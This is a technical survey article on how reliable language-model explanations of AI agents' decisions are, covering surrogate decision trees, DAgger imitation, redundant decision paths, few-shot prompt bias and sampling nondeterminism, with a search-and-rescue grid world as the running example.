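# Reliability of Language-Model Explanations of AI Agent Decisions

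## Agents, explanations and what it means for an explanation to be reliable

Using language models to explain agent decisions is a technique in explainable AI, the part of machine learning research that tries to help people understand how automated systems behave. A language model receives a record of what an agent observed and did, usually with a few worked examples, and writes a short plain-language account of why the agent acted. The agent might be a robot, a game-playing program or a factory scheduling system. People who work beside such a system want to know what it is doing, especially when it does something unexpected. It is now easy to get a fluent account, but much harder to find out whether it is true.

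### Agents and policies

An agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment and picks an action. After each action, the environment moves to a new state that depends on the action and often on chance. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, give the example of a slippery grid on which the action "right" reaches the intended tile with probability 0.8 and otherwise sends the agent to one side. This kind of setting is called a Markov decision process.

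The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. It is written π(a|s), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner's policy may include reversing when it meets stairs (*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, 2026).

If an engineer wrote that rule by hand, anyone who asks why the vacuum reversed can read the rule. Many policies today are neural networks, whose rules people can't read. Reinforcement learning, the usual training method, lets a program try actions, scores the results with a numerical reward and adjusts the network so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The trained network takes a description of the state and outputs only a number for each action. Training did not require it to produce a reason, and its internal arithmetic contains none in a form that a person could read.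 An action may also serve a goal several steps ahead, so someone who watches the agent go east sees only the beginning of what it is doing.

The reasons therefore have to come from outside, after the decision, so researchers call such explanations post hoc. Early systems filled in language templates. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built algorithms that let a robot describe its policy and answer questions from human co-workers. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, turned an agent's formal rules into clauses and combined them into explanatory sentences. The agent acted on those rules, so there was a true reason to report.

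Another group at Georgia Tech modelled explanations on the way people talk. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) recorded players thinking aloud over the arcade game Frogger and trained a neural network to translate an agent's states and actions into the sort of reason a player would give. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) paused the game for ten seconds after every move so that the player could explain it. They acknowledged that such a rationale need not reveal how the agent decided. Their examples illustrate this, as two generators gave different reasons for the same move to the right. The one that received only the area around the frog explained it as avoiding cars, while the one that received the entire board explained it as staying central to gain time to react.

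Researchers began using prompted language models to explain agents' decisions in September 2023. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a record of an agent's decision and a few examples, without a training corpus or further training. *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) followed in November with more detailed measurements, and *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) added three language models and two test environments. Later systems divide the work among several language-model agents. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses five to answer a user's questions about a trained policy, including one that writes code and another that checks results.

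### Explaining another system, or explaining oneself

In a related task with its own large literature, a language model answers a question and then explains its answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call the result a self-explanation and doubt that it reflects the real cause of the answer. They argue that the model has no access to the process that produced the answer, and that asking for an explanation can itself change the answer.

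Here the language model, the explainer, is separate from the agent. The agent has already acted, so asking for an explanation cannot affect the decision. Because the explainer works from observed states and actions, Zhang and colleagues can apply the method to any policy whose behaviour they can sample, regardless of how the policy works internally. But this also means the explainer cannot see those internal workings. In their first paper, Zhang and colleagues include an exchange in which a user asks why the medic in a simulated rescue did not consider a victim in a certain room. GPT-4 could only suggest that the observation might have missed the victim or that the medic might have left that information out of its decision, and the record did not show which was correct.

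Findings about how language models explain their own decisions do not automatically apply to their explanations of another agent's decisions, and a model that is good at the agent's task will not necessarily explain the agent faithfully. Gross and Spieker point out that tests with exact answers usually measure how well a language model performs a task itself, not how faithfully it explains another system's decisions. A model might know the best move in every state and still give the wrong reason for a move made by an agent that plays badly.

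### Why one prompt can yield different explanations

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it picks a stop token.

The text so far begins with the prompt. *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (Singh, Inala and colleagues, 2024) defines few-shot prompting as including a small number of examples in the prompt to help the model understand its task. For an explainer, each example consists of a record, an action and an explanation. Zhang and colleagues put three examples written by a human expert into each prompt. The examples do not change the model's weights. They work only by making some continuations more probable than others, so a different set of examples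 can change the explanation of the same decision.

Even with a fixed prompt, the random sampling of a single token can change the motive an explanation attributes to the agent. Suppose an explanation so far reads "The engineer moves east to reach the", and the model gives "unexplored" a probability of 0.6 and "rubble" 0.4. About four runs in ten will continue with "rubble", and the rest of the explanation will tend to fit that word, because every later token depends on the ones before it.

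The temperature setting, T, controls how strongly the draw favours the likelier token. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. In the example, the probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4 when T = 1 and become about 0.69 and 0.31 when T = 0.5. Temperature 0 means greedy sampling, the limiting case in which the software always takes the most probable token.

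Greedy sampling should return the same text every time, but in practice it often does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the problem to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of additions, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, tiny differences in early tokens can lead to quite different chains of reasoning. With some recent models, users cannot request greedy sampling at all. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature among the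 settings that the model ignores.

Making an explanation repeatable does not make it more accurate. Gross and Spieker ran their explainers once per test at temperature 0, and note that this captures a model's modal behaviour rather than its average. If the wrong word has a probability of 0.6, greedy sampling will choose it every time.

### The search-and-rescue world

Zhang, Campbell and colleagues ran their main experiments in a simulated disaster site. It has 20 rooms in a grid, four from west to east and five from north to south. Room (0, 0) is in the north-west corner. The first coordinate increases eastward and the second southward.

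Two agents work there, an engineer who can remove rubble and a medic who can rescue victims. In each step, an agent either moves to an adjacent room or does its special job. Rubble does not block the way, but it may hide a victim, whom the medic cannot rescue until the engineer has cleared the room. Each agent perceives only the room it is in, but the two share what they have seen, so the state contains both agents' positions, the rubble and victims found so far, and which rooms they have explored.

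The agents follow one of three behaviours:

- Under Search, they explore all the rooms before they remove any rubble or rescue anyone.
- Under Rescue, they deal with rubble and victims as they find them.
- Under Fixed, they ignore rubble, victims and exploration alike and walk a set pattern.

*Understanding Your Agent* calls the Search behaviour "Explore" and the Rescue behaviour "Exploit". The Fixed behaviour is a sanity check. An agent on a set route follows the same path wherever the victims are, so an explainer that attributes a humane purpose to its steps has made that purpose up.

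In their 2025 experiments, Zhang and colleagues generated these behaviours from hand-written policies, so they knew the agent's actual goal at every step and could check explanations against it. This is a strength of the design, since a trained network provides no such record of its goals. The test is also somewhat artificial, because a neural policy may not have one definite aim at a time, as a hand-written Rescue policy does.

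Zhang and colleagues call a state ambiguous when two behaviours, Search and Rescue, can both lead to the agent's current action but lead to different actions at the next step. In their example, the engineer moves east from room (1, 0). Suppose, to fill in the map, that room (3, 0) is unexplored and the agents already know of rubble in room (2, 1). A Search engineer steps east into (2, 0) and then east again to explore (3, 0). A Rescue engineer can take the same first step and then turn south to the rubble. A person or machine that sees only the first step needs other information to tell which behaviour the engineer is following.

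### Four questions about reliability

An explanation can be reliable in several senses, and it may do well in one but badly in another. We can distinguish these senses by asking four questions.

- Does the record match the policy? The record often comes from a surrogate tree, a simple decision tree that imitates the agent, and the imitation can be wrong.
- Does the text match the record? A statement that is factually wrong, or that rests on an unsupported assumption, is a hallucination.
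- Is the named intent the agent's? Intent has three levels: strategy (the overall behaviour), category (the kind of goal) and goal (the specific target).
- Would another sample give the same account? The degree to which repeated samples do so is their agreement.

An explanation can be right about one level of an agent's intent and wrong about another. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the explanation is that the engineer goes south to get closer to rubble in room (0, 4). If the engineer then turns east and clears the rubble in room (1, 1), the explanation has the right category, rubble, but the wrong goal.

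The ambiguous step east shows that the four questions can have different answers. Suppose the engineer is following Search, and the record lists both the unexplored room (3, 0) and the rubble in (2, 1). The explainer writes that the engineer moves east to get closer to the rubble. This sentence is right about where the rubble is, the step does bring the engineer closer to it, and the record supports this motive as well as it supports exploring the room. The explainer might also repeat the sentence word for word in ten more samples. The sentence is still wrong about the intent, because the engineer is about to walk straight past the rubble.

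An explanation can state the intent correctly and still contradict the record, as when the explainer writes that the engineer is going to explore (3, 0) because nobody has found any rubble yet. If only two samples in ten name (3, 0), agreement is poor, but those two are still right about the intent. The record itself can also be wrong. A surrogate tree might choose east, as the policy does, but by testing for rubble where the policy tests for unexplored rooms. An explainer that follows this record exactly will repeat its mistake and cite the rubble.

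This kind of split also appears in real results. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 samples of a Fixed agent's past behaviour, it correctly predicted the agent's next action in more than half the cases but never identified the intent. It had picked up the north–south pattern of the agent's moves but not the reason for it.

Two terms from the wider literature, faithfulness and plausibility, overlap with these questions. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what produced the decision, so the record, the text and the named intent are all relevant to it. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a human reader, and a very plausible explanation can still fail on all four questions.

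Researchers disagree about how faithful an explanation needs to be. Zhang and colleagues concede that no post hoc method guarantees an account of the real decision process, but argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful, just as people get by with rough mental models of other people and their pets. Herrewijnen and colleagues, writing about self-explanations, hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. The faithfulness required depends largely on how the explanation is used. A medic's human partner who wants to know where the engineer will go next can manage with a rough account if it gets the intent right, but in the ambiguous state, the wrong intent would send that partner to the wrong room. A developer looking for a fault in the policy needs a more faithful account, because one that predicts the next move perfectly may still point to the wrong part of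 the system.

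## How a decision is turned into a record

The explainer never sees the policy. It receives a text about one decision, and if that text is wrong, it has nothing to check it against. Zhang and colleagues produce the text in five steps:

1. They collect states and the actions that the agent takes in them.
2. They train a surrogate tree to pick the same actions.
3. They run the state in question through the tree.
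4. They read off the decision path, the list of tests from the root to the leaf.
5. They turn each test into a sentence with a template, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble".

The first two steps happen once for each agent, and the other three repeat for every explanation. The language model is used only after the record is complete.

### Training the surrogate tree

A decision tree is a flow chart of questions about the state. The question at the root is about one feature, such as whether a certain room contains rubble. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which holds an action. To build the tree, a program takes states labelled with the agent's actions, finds the question that best separates the actions, splits the data by the answer and repeats this on each part.

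The obvious way to get the data is to watch the agent at work. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write this kind of plain imitation as

π̂ = argmin over π in Π of E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from d(π\*)

Here π\* is the agent's policy and Π is the set of policies the imitator may use, in this case decision trees. The distribution d(π\*) describes how often the agent visits each state. The loss ℓ(s, π) can simply be 1 if the imitator picks a different action from the agent in state s, and 0 if it picks the same one.

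In plain imitation, one mistake can put the imitator in a state that the agent never visits. The imitator has not been trained on such states, so it is likely to make another mistake. If it errs with probability ε on the agent's states, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average in T steps. At an error rate of 1%, that is up to 25 mistakes in a 50-step episode, compared with half a mistake if one error did not lead to others.

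The method that Ross and colleagues propose is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It changes one part of the objective:

π̂ = argmin over π in Π of E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from d(π)

The states now come from the imitator's own behaviour. Nobody can collect them in advance, because they depend on the tree that is still in training, so DAgger works in rounds:

1. Record the agent's behaviour and train a first tree on it.
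2. Let the current tree act, and note every state it reaches.
3. Ask the agent's policy what it would do in each of those states.
4. Add these states and actions to all the earlier data, and train a new tree on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the tree that does best on validation data.

In the early rounds, the agent can take some of the steps itself, because a poor first tree may reach states that no later tree will.

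The third step requires more access than it may seem. Zhang and colleagues describe their method as using only observed states and actions, but DAgger needs an agent that will answer questions about states it did not choose to visit. A log of its past behaviour is not enough. (The objective that Zhang and colleagues print draws its states from the agent's own policy, which taken literally is plain imitation, but their text describes the DAgger loop.)

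Ross and colleagues prove that, if the loss is convex, after enough rounds at least one of the trained policies will do nearly as well on the states it visits as the best policy in Π does on all the data. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), which introduced a tree-training method called VIPER, points out that the loss for decision trees is not convex, so the guarantee does not apply to them. VIPER still uses a similar loop as a heuristic, so the quality of each surrogate tree needs to be measured.

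DAgger also ignores how much a decision matters, because it learns which action the agent picked but not whether the alternatives were nearly as good or were disastrous. VIPER uses that information, and according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), its trees are significantly smaller than DAgger's, though still not the best possible for their size. Tree size affects the length of the record because every test on the path adds a sentence.

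### What a decision path contains

In the search-and-rescue world, the tree can ask about 100 yes-or-no features, five for each room. Zhang and colleagues print one complete path, for a decision in which the engineer moves east to room (1, 2). It has 32 conditions:

| What the condition is about | Number of conditions |
|---|---|
| The engineer is not in a certain room | 13 |
| A certain room does or does not contain rubble | 11 |
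| The medic is not in a certain room | 5 |
| A certain room does not contain a victim | 2 |
| The agents have explored a certain room | 1 |

Of the 32 conditions, 29 are negative. Only two identify rubble that the engineer could clear, in (2, 2) and (3, 4). Nine others rule out rubble in particular rooms, which eliminates some alternative targets.

The record doesn't state which room the engineer is in. Its 13 conditions about the engineer's position rule out 13 rooms and leave seven. A reader can work out that the engineer is in (0, 2) only from the direction and destination in the action line, and these make all 13 conditions unnecessary.

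The path also doesn't show where the engineer is going. The human expert who wrote the accompanying explanation named the rubble in (2, 2), a sensible guess because that room is only two steps away. But a step east also leads towards (3, 4), and the path contains no rubble test for nine of the rooms, including (0, 2), where the engineer is standing, and (1, 2), which it is about to enter.

The path even covers states in which the rubble motive can't explain a move east. If the engineer is in (2, 2), on top of the rubble, and nothing else changes, all 32 conditions still hold and the tree still outputs "east". An engineer trying to clear the rubble would stay there and clear it. If such states are rare or absent in the data, this mistake has little or no effect on the tree's accuracy.

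Zhang and colleagues hope that the mix of tests in a path will reveal the agent's strategy. They say that Search paths consist largely of tests for exploration, and Rescue paths of tests for rubble. The idea is reasonable, but individual paths can be much less clear. They present this path as an example from a Search engineer, although 11 of its tests concern rubble and only one concerns exploration.

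A path is also local, meaning it contains only the tests that lead to the current action. If the engineer is about to finish a job, the path may contain nothing about the next job.

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people cannot read deep decision trees, although decision trees have a reputation for being readable. One can always list the rules that led to an action, but there are too many for a person to work through. In Zhang and colleagues' pipeline, the language model works through the rules instead and has to select which of the 32 conditions to mention.

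### Conditions that make no difference

Paths with unnecessary tests are common in decision trees, and sometimes unavoidable. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) call a path redundant if some of its tests guarantee the tree's output regardless of the results of the others.

They prove that for some simple rules, every tree that computes the rule exactly must contain redundant tests. Take the rule "go if any of m rooms contains rubble". A tree can test only one room at a time. If that room contains rubble, the answer is "go"; otherwise, the tree has to test another room. The longest path to "go" therefore consists of m − 1 rooms without rubble and a last room with it. The last test alone would be enough to justify "go", so the others are redundant. Testing the rooms in a different order does not help.

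Izza and colleagues also looked for redundancy in trees trained on public datasets. On average, 32.1% of a tree's paths were redundant with one training tool and 46.9% with another. In published trees that researchers had optimised to be small, between 55% and 75% of paths were redundant. All of these trees were classifiers rather than agent policies, so the percentages may not transfer, but the proof applies to any tree.

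A program can quickly remove superfluous tests from a path. It drops one test and checks whether the remaining tests would allow a leaf with a different output. If so, it puts the test back. It repeats this for every other test on the path. For trees from the first tool, this took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree.

Zhang and colleagues give the explainer the path unchanged. Their prompt presents every condition on it as related to the agent's choice, so the explainer may infer a motive from a condition that didn't affect that choice.

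Removing the superfluous tests would help, but the shorter path would still not be the only valid reason for the output. In one tree that Izza and colleagues analyse, the path for one input tests features 1, 2 and 4. Feature 1 is superfluous, because the values of features 2 and 4 are enough to guarantee the output. The values of features 3 and 5 in the same input also guarantee it, but the path tests neither. Which reason appears depends on the order in which the tree tests the features.

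### How often the tree matches the agent

To measure fidelity, Zhang and colleagues ran 5,000 episodes with random starting positions and counted how often the tree picked the same action as the agent. The results for search and rescue were:

| Behaviour | Medic | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 87.72% | 82.94% |
| Rescue | 87.05% | 96.42% |
| Fixed | 100% | 100% |

Fidelity was lower in their two other environments, at 77.90% in a version of the arcade game Pacman and 75.02% in BabyAI, a small grid where the agent has to reach a red ball among other objects. So the tree picked the wrong action about one time in six for the Search engineer and one time in four in BabyAI, which has only three possible actions.

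Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the loss in search and rescue to the ambiguous states they built into the environment, combined with the tree's lack of memory. The tree's output depends only on the current state. Suppose a policy stores its target room. From a certain state, it might go east on six visits out of ten and south on the other four, depending on the target. A tree without memory can match the policy there at most 60% of the time.

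The system gives an explanation only when the tree and the agent pick the same action. If they differ, the record contains the reasons for one action next to the name of another, and a language model may invent a connection. Serafim, Crescenzi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Large Language Models Capabilities to Explain Decision Trees*, gave GPT-3.5 the full text of a tree for classifying iris flowers and the measurements of one flower. When they asked about the correct species, the model explained that the petals were long and wide. When they substituted the wrong species, it changed the petal width to "low", which fits that species but not the flower. This was a single example with an old model, but the rule is meant to prevent this kind of error.

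The drawback is that many decisions get no explanation, including about 17% of the Search engineer's. If mismatches were independent, someone who asked about five moves in a row would get all five explanations only about 39% of the time. But mismatches are probably not spread evenly. A tree is likely to fail on unusual decisions and on those that depend on memory, and people may well be most curious about these. Any accuracy score for path-based explanations also leaves out the unexplained decisions.

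### The same action for different reasons

A tree can pass the matching test every time and still give the wrong reasons. In the earlier example of the engineer in room (1, 0), suppose that only two facts vary: whether there is known rubble in (2, 1), and whether (3, 0) is unexplored. Tree A sends the engineer east if (3, 0) is unexplored, Tree B sends it east if (2, 1) has known rubble, and each sends it south otherwise. Suppose also that, because of how episodes unfold, the two facts are always both true or both false when the engineer gets there.

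| Rubble in (2, 1) | (3, 0) unexplored | Does this state occur? | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | East | East |
| No | No | Yes | South | South |
| Yes | No | No | South | East |
| No | Yes | No | East | South |

The trees agree in every state that occurs, so if the agent's policy is the rule in tree A, both have a fidelity of 100%. But when the engineer goes east, the record from tree A contains an unexplored room, which suggests Search, and the record from B contains rubble, which suggests Rescue.

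DAgger does not solve this problem because it finds new states by following the tree's mistakes, and neither tree makes a mistake that would lead to the states in the last two rows. Someone would have to set up one of the missing states and see what the agent does.

Real features rarely coincide so perfectly, but in the search-and-rescue world, rubble and exploration are linked by design. The state lists rubble in a room only after an agent has explored that room. Listed rubble therefore shows that the room has been explored, and a decision tree can sometimes test for one instead of the other with little loss of fidelity.

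### Trees that change with the data

When two tests are about equally good, chance variation in the data decides which one the tree uses. *Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) studies this problem in trees that imitate other models. If a slightly different sample changes a test near the root, everything below it can change too. Tests near the leaves vary most, and explanations of single decisions usually rely on them. Zhou and colleagues warn that readers of such a tree may learn more about the sample than about the model the tree imitates.

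Their remedy relies on the original model being able to label any input, so the imitator's training data can be almost unlimited. At each split, their program compares the best test with the alternatives and estimates the probability that a different test would come out best on a fresh sample. If that probability is too high, the program generates more inputs and has the model label them. When the gap between two tests is half as large, the program needs about four times as many inputs. Some splits are so close that the program reaches a preset limit and uses the current best test.

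With trees A and B, the gap is exactly zero. More data from the states that occur would never separate them.

According to Zhou and colleagues, if a tree replaces the original model and makes the decisions itself, its path is a true account of how each decision came about, even if chance shaped the tree. But a surrogate tree explains a different model, so its tests should come out the same when someone trains it again. Zhang and colleagues train one tree per agent, so ten explanations of the same decision would all inherit any accident of that tree's training.

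### Other kinds of record

A surrogate tree also needs structured inputs, meaning features with a name and a value. The method cannot work directly from camera images, because a test such as "pixel 4,117 is brighter than 0.6" does not make a meaningful sentence the way "room (2, 2) contains rubble" does. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding a model that extracts named features from the image.

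Someone then has to choose the features, and the record can contain only those. In Pacman, the tree's inputs include walls next to Pacman, ghosts within three cells and the direction of the nearest food. If an agent turned away from a ghost four cells away, the tree could not test for that ghost, and its path would contain some other reason.

**State-action pairs.** Zhang and colleagues also tried a record without a tree, made of sampled states and the actions the agent took in them. This record keeps the agent's real behaviour and the entire state, including the engineer's own room. It has no imitation error, and no decisions need to be skipped because a tree disagrees with the agent. But it doesn't show which features mattered, so the explainer has to work out the agent's rule from a few cases. The format is also harder to read. A state written in sentences takes about 1,200 tokens, so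 Zhang and colleagues used rows of ones and zeros, which take about 440. In ambiguous Search states, GPT-4 did far worse with this record than with paths.

*From Features to Actions* (2026) defines a trajectory as a sequence of states, actions and observations (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁ and so on), and contrasts it with the single input and output that most explanation methods deal with. The sequence can settle questions that one decision leaves open. For example, if the engineer goes east and then south to the rubble, it was not following Search. But when someone asks at the moment of the decision, the next move hasn't happened yet. A trajectory also omits the actions the agent could have taken but didn't.

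**Search trees.** Some agents plan by simulating many possible futures before they act. Monte Carlo tree search, a common method, stores the results in a tree whose branches are possible actions and their outcomes. The planner used this tree to make its decision, so the tree is a record of the planner's own search rather than an imitation of it. The tree also includes the rejected options and their estimated values.

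Such trees are too large to put in a prompt, so An, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, built a system that searches them for the relevant facts. The planner in their study assigns vehicles to passengers in a transport service. A language model sorts the user's question into one of 26 types and rewrites it as a logical expression. Ordinary code evaluates the expression on the search tree, and a language model puts the result into words. With Llama 3.1, the score on an automatic test of factual consistency rose from 25.77% to 67.88%, on the stricter of the two reported scorings. The method works only for agents that plan using such trees, and if the language model translated a question wrongly, the system would give a correct answer to a different question.

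Agents built from language models leave logs, called execution traces, of their tool calls, the results and their own notes. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) collected 548 traces from agents that use tools to answer questions. When they gave the traces directly to a language model and asked for explanations, it failed to produce one for 99 traces, even after 20 attempts each. Some inputs were longer than 250,000 tokens.

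Vineis and colleagues therefore turn each log into a structured report first. A language model splits the user's goal into separate requirements. For each step and requirement, it notes whether the agent behaves as if it has met the requirement and whether the log contains evidence for that. Each positive entry must include a pointer to a place in the log, and ordinary code deletes entries whose pointers are invalid. If the agent treats a requirement as met without evidence, the code labels this "ungrounded".

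To test the pipeline's reports, human annotators filled in the same form by hand for 32 logs. On average, the pipeline's reports matched 81.6% of the human entries. When the same language model filled in the whole form at once, its reports matched 6.1%. A single wrong detail made an entry count as an error, so entries that didn't match could still be partly correct. The model and the form were the same in both cases, so the large difference came from how the record was built.

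Faults in a record can also reach the reader through explanations based on it. Vineis and colleagues used the same language model, with the same instructions, to write explanations from the poorer reports and from the pipeline's reports. Human judges rated 90% of the explanations based on the poorer reports as faithful to those reports, but only 48% as complete enough to explain what the agent had done, compared with 94% of those based on the pipeline's reports.

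Even a good report can cover only what is in the log. The pipeline's score dropped to 64.4% on the traces that Vineis and colleagues took from a public collection. These traces mostly contained the agent's internal reasoning and no explicit tool calls.

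## The prompt and the influence of its examples

The finished record goes into a prompt with four parts: the rules of the environment, a description of the record, the few-shot examples, and the decision to be explained. Zhang and colleagues write the first three parts in advance and keep them the same for every decision, and a program fills in the last. Any mistake or slant in the fixed parts can therefore affect every explanation.

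### The rules of the environment

This part of the prompt describes the grid, the two agents and what each of them can do. It also explains that larger y values lie further south and that rubble doesn't block the way, because GPT-4 assumed the opposite by default in both cases. Without these corrections, the explainer could read every condition in the record correctly and still misjudge which rooms a move leads to.

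The rules describe the environment as a search and rescue game but don't mention the three behaviours, so the explainer has to get these from its training, the record or the examples.

### Instructions for reading the record

According to the next part of the prompt, the agent chooses to look at a subset of features, and these features are "directly related to why the agent chose its action". Neither claim is quite true, since the surrogate tree chose the features and some may be unnecessary. An explainer that took the instruction literally would have to connect the engineer's move east to all 32 conditions on its decision path.

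In their first prompt, in 2023, Zhang and colleagues added that if an important piece of information is missing from the record, it may not be important to the agent's current behaviour. The later prompts omit this sentence, but the researchers still use the idea to explain why decision paths are useful. Because a Search path tests only for exploration, they infer that the agent is ignoring any rubble it can see.

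This inference is sound for the tree. Changing only a feature that is not on the path does not affect the result of any test on the path, so the tree reaches the same leaf. The opposite inference, that a listed feature must have mattered, fails even for the tree. The later prompts thus keep the weaker inference and drop the stronger one.

But people want to know about the agent, and both inferences can be wrong about it. Suppose the engineer follows tree B from the previous section, which tests for rubble, while the surrogate is tree A, which tests for an unexplored room. The record then doesn't mention the rubble. An explainer that assumes the agent ignored anything missing from the record would wrongly conclude that the engineer disregarded the rubble, which was the only thing it considered.

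The exchange about the unrescued victim shows GPT-4 making this inference. GPT-4 had explained that the medic moved east to (3, 3) to get closer to an unexplored room. When the user asked about the victim in (2, 2), GPT-4 suggested that either the observation or the medic had left the victim out. It concluded that, in either case, saving this victim was not among the medic's criteria at that time, which could be a flaw in the medic's algorithm. GPT-4 did not consider that the tree might have left the victim out. It had no reason to, because the prompt describes the agent as selecting the features and never mentions a tree.

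The conclusion was probably right in this case, because Zhang and colleagues present the exchange as an example of questions about Search agents. If so, the supposed flaw was the medic's strategy, which GPT-4 had described correctly one answer earlier.

All versions of the prompt also include a warning that the agent may not act optimally. The first version instructs the explainer to keep this in mind throughout, while the later ones suggest considering it when no reasonable goal seems to fit the features. In an ambiguous state, known rubble provides a reasonable goal even if the engineer is exploring, so the later wording gives the explainer little reason to consider other explanations.

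### What the three examples teach

Each search-and-rescue prompt contains three examples, one for each behaviour. The human expert who wrote the explanations had the same instructions as the language model and did not know which behaviour the agent was following. Zhang and colleagues print only the Search example, in one version for prompts that contain decision paths and another for prompts that contain whole states.

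In both versions, the expert cites rubble to explain the move. In the path version, the expert says the engineer moves east because it is "primarily looking for rooms containing rubble", which describes the Rescue strategy. Under the paper's scoring rule, an explanation gets the strategy wrong if it says a Search engineer prioritizes rubble.

A Search engineer does go to rubble once it has explored every room, so the specific goal could still be correct in this state. The path doesn't show whether any rooms were left to explore, but the other version contains the entire state, in which (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) are unexplored. The engineer moves north from (2, 2) to (2, 1), which brings it closer to all three rooms and to the only known rubble, in (1, 1). A Search engineer would still be exploring at this point, but the expert wrote that the engineer was probably following a strategy of moving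 towards the closest rubble. The papers contain no comment on the mismatch.

One of the main results is that GPT-4 mistook Search agents in ambiguous states for Rescue agents when it received whole states instead of a path. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's own expectations about how such an agent behaves. But the prompt also contained an example in which rubble explained a Search agent's move, and the experiment can't separate the two influences. The example did not determine the answer, though, since GPT-4 still identified most Search agents correctly with the path prompt, which had the same slant.

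Examples also show the explainer which features to cite. Of the 32 conditions on the path, the expert cited only one, the rubble in (2, 2). A language model might learn from this to work out what the whole path suggests, or just to name the nearest rubble. Either approach would produce the expert's explanation, so this example doesn't distinguish between them.

In the BabyAI prompts, the instructions state that the explainer does not know the agent's goal, but the example explanation says that the agent is trying to reach the red ball, which is the target in every BabyAI test case. An explainer can therefore name the right object by copying the example, although it still has to work out where the ball is. All three kinds of prompt contain this hint, so it doesn't favour one over another, but it makes identifying the goal easier than it appears.

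### Two checks on the prompt

Zhang and colleagues charted how often explanations cited each kind of feature, and marked the features that also appeared in the prompt's examples. GPT-4 and human writers emphasised much the same features, which the researchers take as a sign that GPT-4's explanations were useful. Explanations filled in from templates often cited less helpful features, such as rooms the agent was not in.

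The red marks could also mean that GPT-4 was copying the examples' choice of features. The overlap alone isn't enough to tell, because a good example will cite features that matter in many decisions. Testing this would require changing the examples and checking whether the cited features changed with them. None of the three papers by Zhang and colleagues reports such a test.

The 2025 paper does test the format of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues altered it in two ways taken from FormatSpread, a method for checking whether a model's results depend on how a prompt is formatted. They generated new path-based explanations and had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, rank them against explanations from the two other kinds of prompt. The path-based explanations still ranked first in most settings. For example, when GPT-4 explained Search agents using one of the altered formats, they ranked first in 50%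 to 63% of 100 cases, depending on the criterion.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method is fairly insensitive to prompt format. The rankings support a narrower conclusion, that the path-based method still ranks first when the format changes. An explanation can change and still be the best of three. Suppose the path-based explanation is that the engineer is heading for unexplored room (3, 0), and the new format changes the room to (3, 1). If the other two explanations both name rubble, the path-based one will rank first in both formats, even though it gives two different accounts of the same decision. Comparing the old and new explanations with each other would test sensitivity to format directly.

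### What examples do in other tasks

Most evidence about few-shot examples comes from classification, where researchers can count correct labels. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao et al. (2021) gave a small version of GPT-3 four sentences from film reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", and asked it to label others. Changing only the order of the examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, which is close to guessing, to 93.4%.

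The model tended to repeat labels that were frequent among the examples or came near the end. After three positive examples followed by a negative one, it labeled nearly 90% of the test sentences negative. It also repeated the examples when it had to produce an answer rather than choose a label. In a test of factual knowledge, it repeated an answer from one of the four examples 50.2% of the time, about twice as often as it should have.

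In the search-and-rescue prompt, the example for Search gives rubble as the motive. If the example for Rescue does too, as one would expect, rubble is the motive in two of the three examples. An explainer with the same biases as GPT-3 would then favour rubble even before it processed the record.

Zhao and colleagues also measured this kind of bias by keeping the examples but replacing the test sentence with "N/A", which has no content. An unbiased model would give "positive" a probability of 50%, but with one two-example prompt GPT-3 gave it 61.8%. To correct for this, they divided each label's probability by its probability for "N/A" and chose the label with the highest result. This raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

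The same probe could work for an explainer. One would send it the full prompt with an empty record, and note how often it names each behaviour. With invented figures, the correction would look like this:

| | Search | Rescue | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with an empty record | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Probability with the real record | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Real divided by empty | 2.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

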